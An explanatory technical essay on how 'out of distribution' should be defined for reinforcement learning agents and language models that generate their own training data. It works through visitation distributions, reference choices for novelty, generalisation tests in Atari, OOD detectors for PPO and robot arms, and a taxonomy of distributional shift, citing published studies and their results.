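# What counts as out of distribution for an agent that creates its own training data

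## Why "out of distribution" is unclear when an agent gathers its own data

In machine learning, data are out of distribution (OOD) when they come from a different probability distribution than the data a model learned from. The term comes from supervised learning, in which someone collects labelled examples, fits a model to them and then runs the model on new examples. For a classifier that learned from daytime photographs, night photographs are out of distribution, and its error rate on daytime test photographs is a poor guide to how often it will be wrong on them.

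Many learning systems have no fixed set of training examples. A game-playing program can learn from the games it plays, and a language model can learn from its own attempts at mathematics problems. Each round of learning changes the system's behaviour, which changes the data for the next round. Calling an input "out of distribution" for such a system is therefore unclear unless we specify which of several possible distributions we mean.

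### The definition for a fixed training set

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey, give the usual definitions. Write $X$ for the input, such as a photograph, and $Y$ for the label, such as "dog". Training examples come from a joint distribution $P^{tr}(X,Y)$ and test examples from $P^{te}(X,Y)$. The test data are in distribution if the two are equal and out of distribution if they differ. Covariate shift is the case in which the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not:

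$$P^{tr}(X)\neq P^{te}(X),\qquad P^{tr}(Y\mid X)=P^{te}(Y\mid X).$$

In the survey's example, a classifier's training photographs show dogs on grass, and its test photographs include a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The picture is unusual, but the right label is still "dog". If $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, the survey calls this semantic or concept shift, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown a fox.

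The definition is based on how training works. Training lowers the average loss on the training examples (the empirical risk), but the user wants a low expected loss on the data the model will be used on (the true risk). With enough training examples from the same distribution as that data, the empirical risk approaches the true risk. If the distributions differ, this is no longer guaranteed.

The definition compares two distributions, so it doesn't apply to a single photograph. In practice, people also call a single input OOD if it would be very rare or impossible under $P^{tr}$. In both uses, people assume that $P^{tr}$ exists before the model does and that the model's outputs can't change it.

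### States, actions and visits

In reinforcement learning that assumption fails. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a next state. In an Atari game the state might be the last few screens, the action a joystick move and the reward the change in score. The agent's policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1.

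Many algorithms also learn a value function, $V^{\pi}(s)$, which is the expected sum of discounted rewards from starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$. Because a state's value depends on the policy, the correct value can change while a network is still learning it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) notes the related difficulty that its algorithm's learning targets depend on the network's weights, whereas in supervised learning the targets are fixed before learning begins.

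The inputs move as well. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a whole run, or trajectory $\tau$, as a product:

$$p_{\pi}(\tau)=d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $H$ is the last step, $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Together with the rewards, $d_0$ and $T$ are the rules of the world. The policy is a factor in the product at every step, so changing the policy changes which runs are likely even if $d_0$ and $T$ stay the same.

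From the runs one can work out how often each state occurs under a given policy, which is the state visitation distribution. Its discounted form, for an agent that starts in $s_0$, appears in *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) as

$$d^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s\mid s_0,\pi).$$

The last factor is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so the result is a probability distribution. With $\gamma=0.9$, the starting state has weight 0.1, the next state 0.09, and the state ten steps in about 0.035. Equivalently, if the run stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, $d^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)$ is the probability that it stops in $s$. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the quantity as close to a count of visits,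 slightly "warped" because later visits count less. If the starting state is random, one averages over the possible starts.

This distribution is the nearest thing a reinforcement learning agent has to $P^{tr}(X)$, and it has a $\pi$ in it.

### Which policy the data come from

Algorithms differ in which policy's data they can use. On-policy data come from the policy being trained, while off-policy data come from any other policy, such as a human demonstrator or an earlier version of the same agent. A simple on-policy algorithm runs the current policy, updates it using the resulting data, and then discards the data. An off-policy algorithm can keep the data in a replay buffer, a store of past steps that it samples at random.

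Mnih and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 10 million frames with a buffer that held the most recent million. By the end of training, nine tenths of what an agent had seen was no longer in its buffer, and the remaining tenth came from a long succession of slightly different policies. They wanted this mixing because averaging over many past policies smooths learning and helps avoid oscillation. But the buffer makes the "training set" a sliding window over the agent's own past. A single update can also combine old data with new choices. Murphy notes that one such method takes its states from the buffer and its actions from the current policy, so the states may be off-policy while the actions are on-policy.

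Offline reinforcement learning is the extreme case of off-policy learning. Someone collects a dataset once, and the agent learns from it without ever acting in the world. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unsafe, but hospitals have records of what physicians did. The training set is fixed again, so OOD has a fairly plain meaning, which is whatever the records do not contain. But the states encountered at test time still depend on the policy. The goal is to find a policy that acts differently from the physicians, and presumably better, so it will bring about different states.

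Self-play, in which an agent learns a game by playing against itself or copies of itself, adds a further complication. The program TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way. The opponent's replies are part of the learner's environment, so the transition rule $T$ changes whenever the opponent does, even though the rules of backgammon stay the same.

### Language models as policies

A language model fits the same scheme. It writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action as the next token. The transition adds that token to the text. Unless the model uses outside tools, no dice or opponent affect the next state, and the model has written everything in the state except the prompt.

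Supervised fine-tuning trains such a model on a fixed dataset of demonstrations, raising the probability of the token that came next after each stretch of text. The states come from the dataset, so they don't change as the model does. If the model makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation while working alone, every later state contains that mistake, and a dataset of solutions without mistakes has no such states. Nie classifies supervised fine-tuning as off-policy for these reasons.

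In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, for instance by running the code the model wrote against hidden tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning first and then this kind of reinforcement learning. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, write the quantity to maximise as

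$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim \mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the model's response and $R$ is the score from the checking program. The prompts have a fixed distribution and the responses do not. In their experiments each training step uses 256 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, with up to 16,384 tokens per response. That makes 4,096 responses and as many as 67 million states, nearly all of which contain text the model has only just written.

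People call this kind of training on-policy, but that is only roughly true. Song and colleagues make eight updates after each batch of responses, so the eighth update learns from text written by a model seven updates old. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) explains that the program that generates the text and the program that trains the model also compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, so even a pipeline that waits for every update before generating more text yields slightly off-policy data. Large systems for training agents typically generate and train at the same time, which makes the data stale. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) treats this staleness as a separate problem from the numerical one.

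Two quantities help to describe how a policy has changed. Entropy measures how spread out its choices are in a given state:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The KL divergence measures how far one policy is from another, $\mu$, in the same state:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot\mid s))=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}.$$

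Both are measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. KL divergence is zero only when the two policies agree, and it is not symmetric, so a KL figure is ambiguous unless its direction is stated. Suppose one policy chooses evenly between two actions and another chooses them 90% and 10% of the time. The divergence of the even policy from the lopsided one is 0.51 nats, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.37 nats.

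### A fork with two rooms

Suppose an agent begins each episode at a fork, goes left or right into a room, and stops. The right-hand room gives a reward of 1 and the left-hand room gives none. The agent makes one record per episode, in the room it enters, and learns from those records.

At first the policy goes left 90% of the time, so 1,000 episodes yield about 900 records from the left room and 100 from the right. After an update, the policy goes left 10% of the time, and the next 1,000 episodes yield about 100 records from the left room and 900 from the right. The left room's share of the training data has dropped from 90% to 10%, although nothing about the doors, rooms or payments has changed. Mnih and colleagues describe the same effect in a video game, where the training samples switch sides when the best move switches from left to right.

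By the formal definition, the second batch is out of distribution relative to the first. If the input is the room and the label is the reward, this is pure covariate shift, because each room still gives the same reward. But the label could also be the value of being at the fork. Ignoring discounting, that value rises from 0.1 under the old policy to 0.9 under the new one, so the relation between input and label has changed too. The entropy of the choice at the fork is 0.33 nats under both policies, so tracking entropy alone would miss the change, but the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 1.76 nats.

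Whether a state is out of distribution depends on the reference distribution, meaning the data it is compared with, and researchers have not agreed on which data to use. Suppose an agent enters the left room in episode 2,001, after about 1,000 earlier visits. The room accounts for half of all the agent's records but only a tenth of the latest thousand, and its share will soon fall to a hundredth if the policy keeps changing in the same direction. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field defines "distributional shift" inconsistently, and it does not automatically count an ordinary policy update as a change in the environment.

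An agent's actions determine which states it sees next, and so affect the data it gathers. Performative prediction studies a similar effect, in which a deployed prediction can change the people it is about. In self-play, the agent also affects its data through its opponents, which are copies of it and improve or change style when it does. When a language model learns from its own output, what it wrote earlier becomes part of what it learns from later.

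## Choosing the data against which novelty is judged

Suppose an agent learns its way around a building in ten rounds of 100 episodes, updating its policy after each round. Each episode ends in one room. The number of episodes per round that end in the storeroom is 50, 40, 30, 20, 10, 5, 3, 1, 1 and finally 0. The storeroom therefore accounts for 160 of the 1,000 episodes, or 16% of the agent's history, but none of the data from the last round. If someone now puts the agent in the storeroom, is it out of distribution?

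Researchers have used at least four reference distributions, and they don't give the same answer.

The narrowest choice is the current policy's state visitation distribution. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) applies this to a robot. A camera records images while the trained policy runs under normal conditions, and a later image counts as anomalous if it is too far from its nearest neighbour among the recorded images. The storeroom is new by this standard, but 100 episodes without a visit are weak evidence. If the policy still entered the room in 3% of episodes, 100 episodes without a visit would happen about one time in twenty ($0.97^{100}\approx 0.05$), so the data only support a visit rate below about 3%.

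A second choice is everything the agent has seen in training, which makes the storeroom familiar. One can also give recent data more weight. A replay buffer that holds the last 300 episodes contains two storeroom visits, or 0.7%. If each round instead counts half as much as the round after it, the room's share is

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{10}2^{-(10-k)}\,n_k}{100\sum_{k=1}^{10}2^{-(10-k)}}\approx 1.3\%,$$

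where $n_k$ is the number of visits in round $k$. Whether 1.3% is rare enough to count as new depends on a threshold that somebody has to pick.

A much wider reference is the set of states that some policy could reach, whether or not this agent has ever followed such a policy. The storeroom belongs to this set. The last option is to compare everything with the starting model's data. If the first round came from the starting policy, the storeroom's share of that data is 50%, however much the agent changes afterwards.

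Two more rooms show further differences between the definitions. The first has an open door, but the agent has never gone in. The second has no door, so the agent can only be there if someone edits the simulator.

| Reference distribution | Storeroom | Open room, never entered | Sealed room | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy's visits | New | New | New | Catching errors in an on-policy learner |
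| Whole training history | Familiar (16%) | New | New | Planning exploration |
| History weighted towards recent data | Borderline (0.7% or 1.3%) | New | New | Catching errors in a learner with a replay buffer |
| States some policy could reach | Familiar | Familiar | New | Crediting generalisation |
| Starting model's data | Familiar (50%) | New | New | Measuring how far training has moved the agent |

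Judging novelty against the whole history gives the same results for these three rooms as judging it against the starting model, but the results would differ for a room that the agent discovered in round five. Some researchers count only a change in the world as a shift, and by that definition the agent's loss of interest in the storeroom isn't one. The row in which a room counts as familiar even though the agent has never been inside makes sense if the aim is to decide how much credit an agent deserves for coping there.

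### Crediting generalisation

In supervised learning, researchers usually test generalisation on examples held out from training. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) argues that this works badly for an agent that gathers its own data. Holding out some of the collected data tests how well the agent uses the data it has, but not how well it explored. An outside evaluator may also have the trained agent and the environment but no record of the training episodes, and so be unable to tell whether the agent has already been in a given test state.

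Their solution was to sort states by how an agent could get to them. Let $\alpha$ be a small positive number and $\pi$ the trained policy. Then

$$S_{\text{on}}=\{s:\Pr(\text{reach }s\mid\pi)>\alpha\},$$

$$S_{\text{reachable}}=\{s:\Pr(\text{reach }s\mid\pi')>\alpha\text{ for some policy }\pi'\}.$$

The states in $S_{\text{on}}$ are on-policy. Off-policy states are those in $S_{\text{reachable}}$ but not in $S_{\text{on}}$, and all remaining states are unreachable. (An off-policy *state* is different from off-policy *data*. The storeroom is an off-policy state today, but the visits to it in round one were on-policy data when they happened.) The full set of states contains only those for which the rules of the game define what happens next. This excludes a screen of random pixels, so such a screen doesn't count as an unreachable state.

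Since the definition allows any policy, a reachable state can be very hard to find. If getting to a room takes 20 correct choices in a row among five moves, an agent moving at random would get there about once in 95 trillion tries, but the room is still reachable because some policy makes all 20 choices correctly. The threshold $\alpha$ matters when the environment itself is random. If a door opens in one episode out of a million, the room behind it is unreachable when $\alpha$ is 0.001. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) counts any probability above zero, which would make the same room reachable.

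In each group of states, the agent has to pass two tests:

$$|\hat v(s)-v_{\pi}(s)|<\delta,\qquad v^{*}(s)-v_{\pi}(s)<\beta.$$

Here $\hat v$ is the agent's estimate of a state's value, $v_\pi$ is the value its policy obtains, and $v^*$ is the best value any policy could obtain. So the estimate must be accurate and the behaviour nearly optimal. Witty and colleagues call success on on-policy states repetition, success on off-policy states interpolation, and success on unreachable states extrapolation. For interpolation and extrapolation, the tests apply to the value of each action.

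An agent that stores a separate number for every square of a small grid shows why they put so much weight on the unreachable states. With enough exploration, it can visit every reachable square and learn the right value for each. It then passes the tests for repetition and interpolation and fails only the test for extrapolation. Yet hardly anyone would say that it generalises, because in a lookup table, learning the value of one square doesn't change the value stored for any other.

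The experiment used Amidar, an Atari game somewhat like Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns reward the first time it crosses each line segment. Touching any of the five enemies ends the episode. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version, Intervenidar, that lets a researcher move the player or the enemies and fill in any of the 88 segments. They trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action from the screen and take the one with the highest estimate. They stopped training when reward levelled off, after about 50 million actions.

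They produced off-policy states by having the agent take over partway through a game from a person or a differently built agent, or by having it play normally and then make 10 or 20 random moves. They produced unreachable states by editing the board before play began. They removed one to four enemies, shifted an enemy along its track, added a segment, filled one to four segments, or started the player in a random place.

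In the paper's opening example, the board was normal except that one segment was already filled. No sequence of moves can produce that state, because the player has to travel to a segment to fill it, and by then the enemies have moved. Although the agent was slightly closer to finishing the level than usual, its reward fell by an order of magnitude. Across all the tests, filled segments and random player positions hurt performance the most. The agent mostly stood still, and it often ended the episode without crossing a single segment.

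Some of these boards could have been harder than the normal one, so Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on each kind of edited board. Agents trained with filled segments earned 77% of what the original agent earned on the normal board, and those trained with random starting positions earned 90%, so those boards were mostly learnable. But agents trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, which is hard to explain because that game should be easier.

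On the normal board, the errors in the network's value estimates were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated, and the conditions with the largest overestimates also had the lowest rewards. This makes the agent's own value estimate a poor warning signal, since the network predicted plenty of reward in states where the agent then stood still.

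Witty and colleagues then tried to train agents that would cope better. Stopping training earlier and shrinking the network's fully connected layers each helped a little. Making 50 random moves at the start of every training episode helped most. The agent trained this way beat the original in every condition, and its total reward was nearly double the original's on the games taken over from people and on all the edited boards.

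I find the last result the most informative part of the study. Random opening moves can't fill a segment before the game starts, so the edited boards were as unreachable as before, but the agent still did better on them.

*Explore-Go* (2024) treats training on more of the reachable states as an implicit form of data augmentation, which varies training examples so that a network relies less on accidental details. Whether a state is "unreachable" therefore depends on the rules of the environment, not on how different the state is from what the agent has seen.

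A state that was unreachable during training can still be in-distribution. Suppose an agent trains on 50 mazes from a random generator and is then tested on a new one from the same generator. The agent could not have reached any state in the new maze during training, but *Training on Irrelevant States* classes this kind of test as in-distribution because all the mazes come from the same generator.

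The Amidar experiment covered one game and one family of algorithms, and it is now eight years old. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a broader test with HackAtari, a tool that alters Atari games by overwriting their memory. Most of the alterations make the game easier. On 17 games, every type of agent they tested scored clearly lower on the altered versions, although one type, IMPALA, stayed above the expert human level on average. In a parallel study with 128 participants, people adapted far better.

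These results support the finding that trained agents are brittle, but many of them concern a different kind of novelty. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle freezes while the ball travels towards the agent. Agents failed because they had learned to use that paddle as a guide to the ball's height. Freezing the paddle changes the transition rule, which Witty and colleagues would classify as transfer to a new task. Moving the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one to three pixels is closer to their Amidar experiments.

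### Catching errors

An alarm should go off when the agent is in a state where it is likely to act badly. That depends on what the network can do now, and the agent can still act badly in a state it has visited many times.

In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) concluded that for an on-policy learner only a narrow band of states, along the routes of the active policy, counts as in distribution. They studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular on-policy algorithm. Once PPO's policy has settled on certain routes, states away from those routes stop appearing in its training data. Further updates still alter the weights that produced sensible outputs in those states. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

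Which data count as familiar depends on how the agent learns. An agent with a large replay buffer still trains on states that its recent policies no longer visit, so those states count as familiar too. An offline learner trains repeatedly on its whole dataset, including the poor runs, so all of that data counts as familiar.

They assumed this and didn't test it directly. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) came close to testing it in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They taught simulated cars to park in four kinds of space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO's success at the first task collapsed after the first switch. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with a buffer of one million steps, kept its success at that task until about step 1.25 million. By then, half of the first task's data had dropped out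 of the buffer, and the remaining half made up a quarter of the buffer's contents.

The same algorithms learned the tasks about as well when training mixed all four as when it covered each alone, so limited capacity did not explain the forgetting. The forgetting was also hard to prevent without old data. When Nolle and colleagues added a penalty to PPO for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks, the average drop in success on those tasks shrank only from 0.90 to 0.76 at best. PPO and SAC differ in more than the buffer, and here the researchers changed the task, whereas in the storeroom the agent went elsewhere. Still, the timing of SAC's decline fits the view that a state stays familiar for about as long as the agent keeps training on it.

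The agent's 160 visits to the storeroom therefore matter little if it learns with PPO. If it instead keeps all 1,000 episodes in a buffer, about one training sample in six still comes from the storeroom, so an alarm there would probably be a nuisance.

### Building an alarm into an on-policy learner

Bykovets and colleagues then compared several detectors for PPO. Each obtains multiple outputs for the same state and treats disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. An ensemble uses four separate networks. Monte Carlo Dropout uses one network and switches off random units each time, while Monte Carlo Dropconnect switches off random connections. Masksembles, a method from image classification, uses a few fixed masks to create sub-networks that partly overlap, and the user can set the amount of overlap.

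The familiar states came from running each trained policy in its normal environment. For simulated robots, the new states came from changing gravity, friction or the dimensions of the body. For Atari games, they came from recordings of people playing advanced levels that the agents had not reached. Those levels are reachable by Witty and colleagues' definition, so the benchmark mixes two kinds of novelty that this definition separates.

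The usual score for such detectors is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen new state gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for two of the robots, Ant and Walker2d, with disagreement between value estimates as the novelty score:

| Method | Ant: reward | Ant: AUROC | Walker2d: reward | Walker2d: AUROC |
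|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,190 | none | 2,959 | none |
| Masksembles | 4,885 | 0.82 | 2,328 | 0.76 |
| Monte Carlo Dropout | 2,471 | 0.31 | 657 | 0.40 |
| Monte Carlo Dropconnect | 1,611 | 0.54 | 859 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble | 989 | 0.17 | 129 | 0.97 |

The ensemble's 0.97 on Walker2d is close to worthless, although it looks like the best result in the table. The ensemble's policy had collapsed and produced hardly any variation, so the familiar states were all nearly alike and almost any other state stood out. A bad policy can therefore raise the score of a detector that compares states with those the current policy visits.

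The table reflects a trade-off between reward and detection. Disagreement is only informative if the sub-models differ. But PPO needs each sub-model to learn from its own recent behaviour, and the sub-models shared one pool of data, so the more they differed, the more of that pool was off-policy for each. In a search over 190 settings per method and environment, adding sub-models improved detection while reward stagnated or fell. Masksembles did comparatively well because its overlap setting lets the user choose an intermediate level of difference between sub-models. It still earned less reward than ordinary PPO in seven of the eight environments, and Monte Carlo Dropout was the better detector in some games, including Ms. Pac-Man.

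Training the ensemble members separately didn't solve the problem. In supervised learning, separate members share a dataset, but here each one gathered its own data and learned its own way of moving. On the Swimmer robot, single members averaged a reward of about 171, but the four acting together averaged 0.4.

Ensembles had looked better a year earlier, when Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested off-policy learners in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and judged ensembles the best detectors overall. The ensembles' top AUROC was 0.993 on a pole-balancing task but only 0.619 on a pendulum task. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the tasks in the earlier one were simpler and each score was the best from many altered environments. Still, we would expect this difference if shared data suit off-policy learners and harm on-policy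 ones.

### How the definition changes a detector's score

A detector's measured performance depends on what the tester labels as unknown, even when the policy and the detector are fixed. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Can you trust your Agent?* with a robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target.

They distinguish three reasons why a situation may be unknown to an agent: the environment has changed, the agent never explored that part of it, or the agent didn't learn enough from what it saw, which includes forgetting. The open room is an example of the second, and the storeroom may be an example of the third. Their experiment deals with the first.

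The strictest definition they consider treats everything the agent did not meet in training as unknown. This is attractive for safety arguments, but it leaves no room for generalisation. Looser definitions accept whatever is similar enough to the training data, whether in single states, whole trajectories, the way the environment responds to actions, or something more abstract such as the task. They built a detector for each of the first three. One measures the distance to the nearest recorded state, another predicts several future states from the sequence so far, and the third, PEDM, predicts the next state from the current state and action.

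In the normal environment the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. Haider and colleagues then tested five changes: a box twice as large in each dimension, a box 20 times as heavy, a sphere in place of the box, a box near the edge of the table, and a box that moved by itself. They first scored the detectors in the standard way, labelling every step in a changed environment as unknown. The average AUROCs were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90, so under this scoring the choice of detector appears to matter little.

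Next they asked whether the alarm would have prevented an accident, which they defined as the box falling from more than 10 cm. They replayed each episode that ended in an accident to find the last moment when stopping the arm would have avoided it, and counted only alarms before that moment as successes. The detectors raised the alarm in time to prevent 52%, 55% and 65% of the preventable accidents, and their false-positive rates were between 81% and 85%.

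The ranking also came to depend on the kind of change. With the heavy box, the nearest-state detector caught 10% of preventable accidents in time and PEDM caught 43%, since a heavy box looks normal until the arm tries to move it. With the box near the edge, the nearest-state detector caught 92% and PEDM caught 75%. The false alarms occurred because most of the novelty in some of these environments did no harm. The arm still succeeded in 82 of 100 episodes with the heavy box and in 89 with the box near the edge.

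Haider and colleagues also define "unknown" differently from how their detectors measure it. They use the word for situations that did not occur during training, which is the whole-history definition. But the detectors learned what is normal from 100 episodes of the finished policy, after a training run of 3 million steps, so they measured distance from the current policy's visits. If the agent had often entered a storeroom and then abandoned it, the storeroom would be known under the paper's definition, but the detectors would classify it as unknown.

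Newer tests also use the finished policy as the reference, but they show that the reference must account for the time step as well. A spacecraft in a landing game starts each episode high up and ends it on the ground, so the late steps of a normal flight differ from the early ones. If a tester introduces a fault partway through and compares the steps after it with the steps before it, a detector whose score simply rises with time will seem to work. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) therefore compares each step after the fault with the same time step of a fault-free episode. Under this rule, the AUROC of one of its eight detectors fell from 0.90 to 0.54. No detector was best for all nine kinds of fault, and the best score for delayed observations was 0.70.

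That benchmark used a single policy in a single game. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran a larger test in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, with 15 detectors in six environments and ten policies in each environment. When they labelled the later part of normal episodes as anomalous, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect an anomaly, although there was none. With the time steps matched, their new detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. It compares a model that predicts the next state with one that predicts the previous state. A version with only the forward model did about as well and raised the alarm slightly sooner, so they recommend that simpler version.

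Another detector implements the current-policy definition most literally, by measuring how far a state and action lie from those the policy normally produces. It came tenth, with 0.862. Checking whether the environment responds normally worked better than checking whether the agent is in a normal place. However, all the faults in these two benchmarks corrupt the sensors, the motors or the physics, and none puts the agent in an ordinary part of the environment that its policy has stopped visiting. In the storeroom, the floor and the door behave as they always did, so a detector that only checks the next state against the last could easily raise no alarm while the agent acts badly.

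### Measuring change and planning exploration

A fixed starting model is of limited use for an alarm because it doesn't reflect what the agent has since learned or forgotten. But because it stays the same, comparing against it shows small changes adding up that a comparison with last week's policy would miss. In language models, *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets.

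The direction of the divergence matters. Suppose the starting policy went to the storeroom in half of its episodes and the current policy never does. If we record only whether each episode includes the storeroom, the divergence of the current policy from the starting one is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The divergence of the starting policy from the current one is infinite, because the starting policy often did something that the current one never does. If the current policy still went there once in 100 episodes, the two figures would be 0.64 and 1.61 nats. The divergence of the starting policy from the current one is therefore the better measure for detecting abandoned behaviour.

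For exploration, the states worth a first visit are those that some policy could reach but that don't appear in the agent's history. In the building, that means the open room. The current policy's visits are a poor guide, because the storeroom looks new again as soon as the agent stops going there. A reward for novelty would then send the agent back until the room became familiar, and the cycle would repeat. If the agent counts all 160 visits in its history, it has little reason to return, which is sensible unless it has forgotten how to act in the storeroom or someone has rearranged the shelves.

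## Separating changes the agent causes from changes in the world

The storeroom may have dropped out of the agent's data because the agent learned that the room isn't worth the walk, or because someone locked the door. Either way, the last round contains 100 episodes without a visit, so we can't tell which happened by counting visits. The cause affects what to do next, because a locked door would make some of the agent's old records of the storeroom false, while a change in the agent's behavior alone would leave them true.

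Treating novelty as a property of the process that generates the data is attractive mainly because it separates changes the agent causes from changes in the world. On this view, nothing has shifted as long as the rules that produce the agent's experience stay the same, however unusual its latest states look. Wibowo and colleagues have turned this idea into a taxonomy.

### The components of one step

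They start from a single step of interaction. The environment is in state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to $s'$ and pays a reward $r$. The observation is separate from the state because an agent may not see everything, as when a robot has a camera image but not its exact position. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

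$$\Pr(\text{step})=d(s)\;O(o\mid s)\;\pi(a\mid o)\;T(s'\mid s,a)\;R(r\mid s,a,s').$$

Each factor corresponds, in order, to a component that can change:

| Component | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | Episodes start in the loading bay, not the lobby |
| Observation mechanism | A knock tilts the robot's camera |
| Policy implementation | The same network runs on a chip with coarser arithmetic |
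| Transition dynamics | Fresh wax makes the robot skid on turns |
| Reward mechanism | Deliveries to the storeroom stop paying |

A distributional shift is a difference in this joint distribution caused by a change in at least one component. The first factor is the initial-state distribution only at the start of an episode. At later steps it also depends on the agent's past actions, so Wibowo and colleagues treat a change in the visitation distribution as an effect of a shift or of learning, never as a source of shift.

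Separating the policy being optimised from its implementation keeps ordinary updates from counting as shifts, even though the policy is one of the factors. Learning changes the network's weights to raise the reward. The implementation is the mechanism that turns those weights and an observation into an action, and an ordinary update does not change it.

This exclusion is a choice, since an earlier version of the same paper classed any change in the policy between two periods as an "internal" shift, including changes that came from learning.

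The earlier version also has a worked example of an implementation change. A network estimates the values of two actions as −0.12 and −0.39, so it takes the first. After conversion to 8-bit integers, the estimates become −0.26 and 0.07, and the choice flips. The flip comes from a scaling error rather than the lower precision. The calculation adds constants scaled by 127 to products scaled by 127². With matching scales, the estimates are −0.13 and −0.39, so the first action still wins. This is still a fair example of an implementation change, since a scaling bug in a robot's software would have the same effect.

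### Testing one component at a time

Wibowo and colleagues tested DQN (the deep Q-network method from the Atari work) and the on-policy methods PPO and A2C in Gridworld, a simple environment in which an agent moves from square to square towards a goal. They changed one component after episode 250 of 400 and let learning continue. They ran each condition five times. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines success before and after the change, success at the end and the time taken to recover.

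| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation mechanism | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Initial-state distribution | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Policy implementation | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Reward mechanism | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

DQN adapted best and PPO worst when the dynamics changed, but the reverse was true when the observations changed, so testing only one kind of change would give a different conclusion from testing only the other. The results vary a lot between runs, and several of the gaps are small compared with that variation, but the reversal between those two rows is large.

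The score mixes recovery from the change with ordinary learning. PPO's success rate was only 73% before the change in policy implementation, so PPO probably had more to learn, and the rate rose to 81% afterward. Wibowo and colleagues plot a run without any change for comparison, but they don't subtract it from the score.

An experiment in the earlier version shows how a change in reward can be mistaken for a change in the agent's behaviour. The experiment froze a trained DQN agent and then penalised it for reaching the goal after a deadline. Its success rate collapsed because late arrivals now counted as failures. The agent must have been behaving as before, since a frozen policy doesn't respond to rewards.

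They also sorted 11 published studies by the component each one changed. Seven changed the transition dynamics, seven changed the initial-state distribution (some changed both), and one changed the reward. None changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. They chose the studies as illustrations, so other studies may have tested those two components. Still, a claim of robustness to "distributional shift" in any of the 11 applies to fewer kinds of shift than the term suggests.

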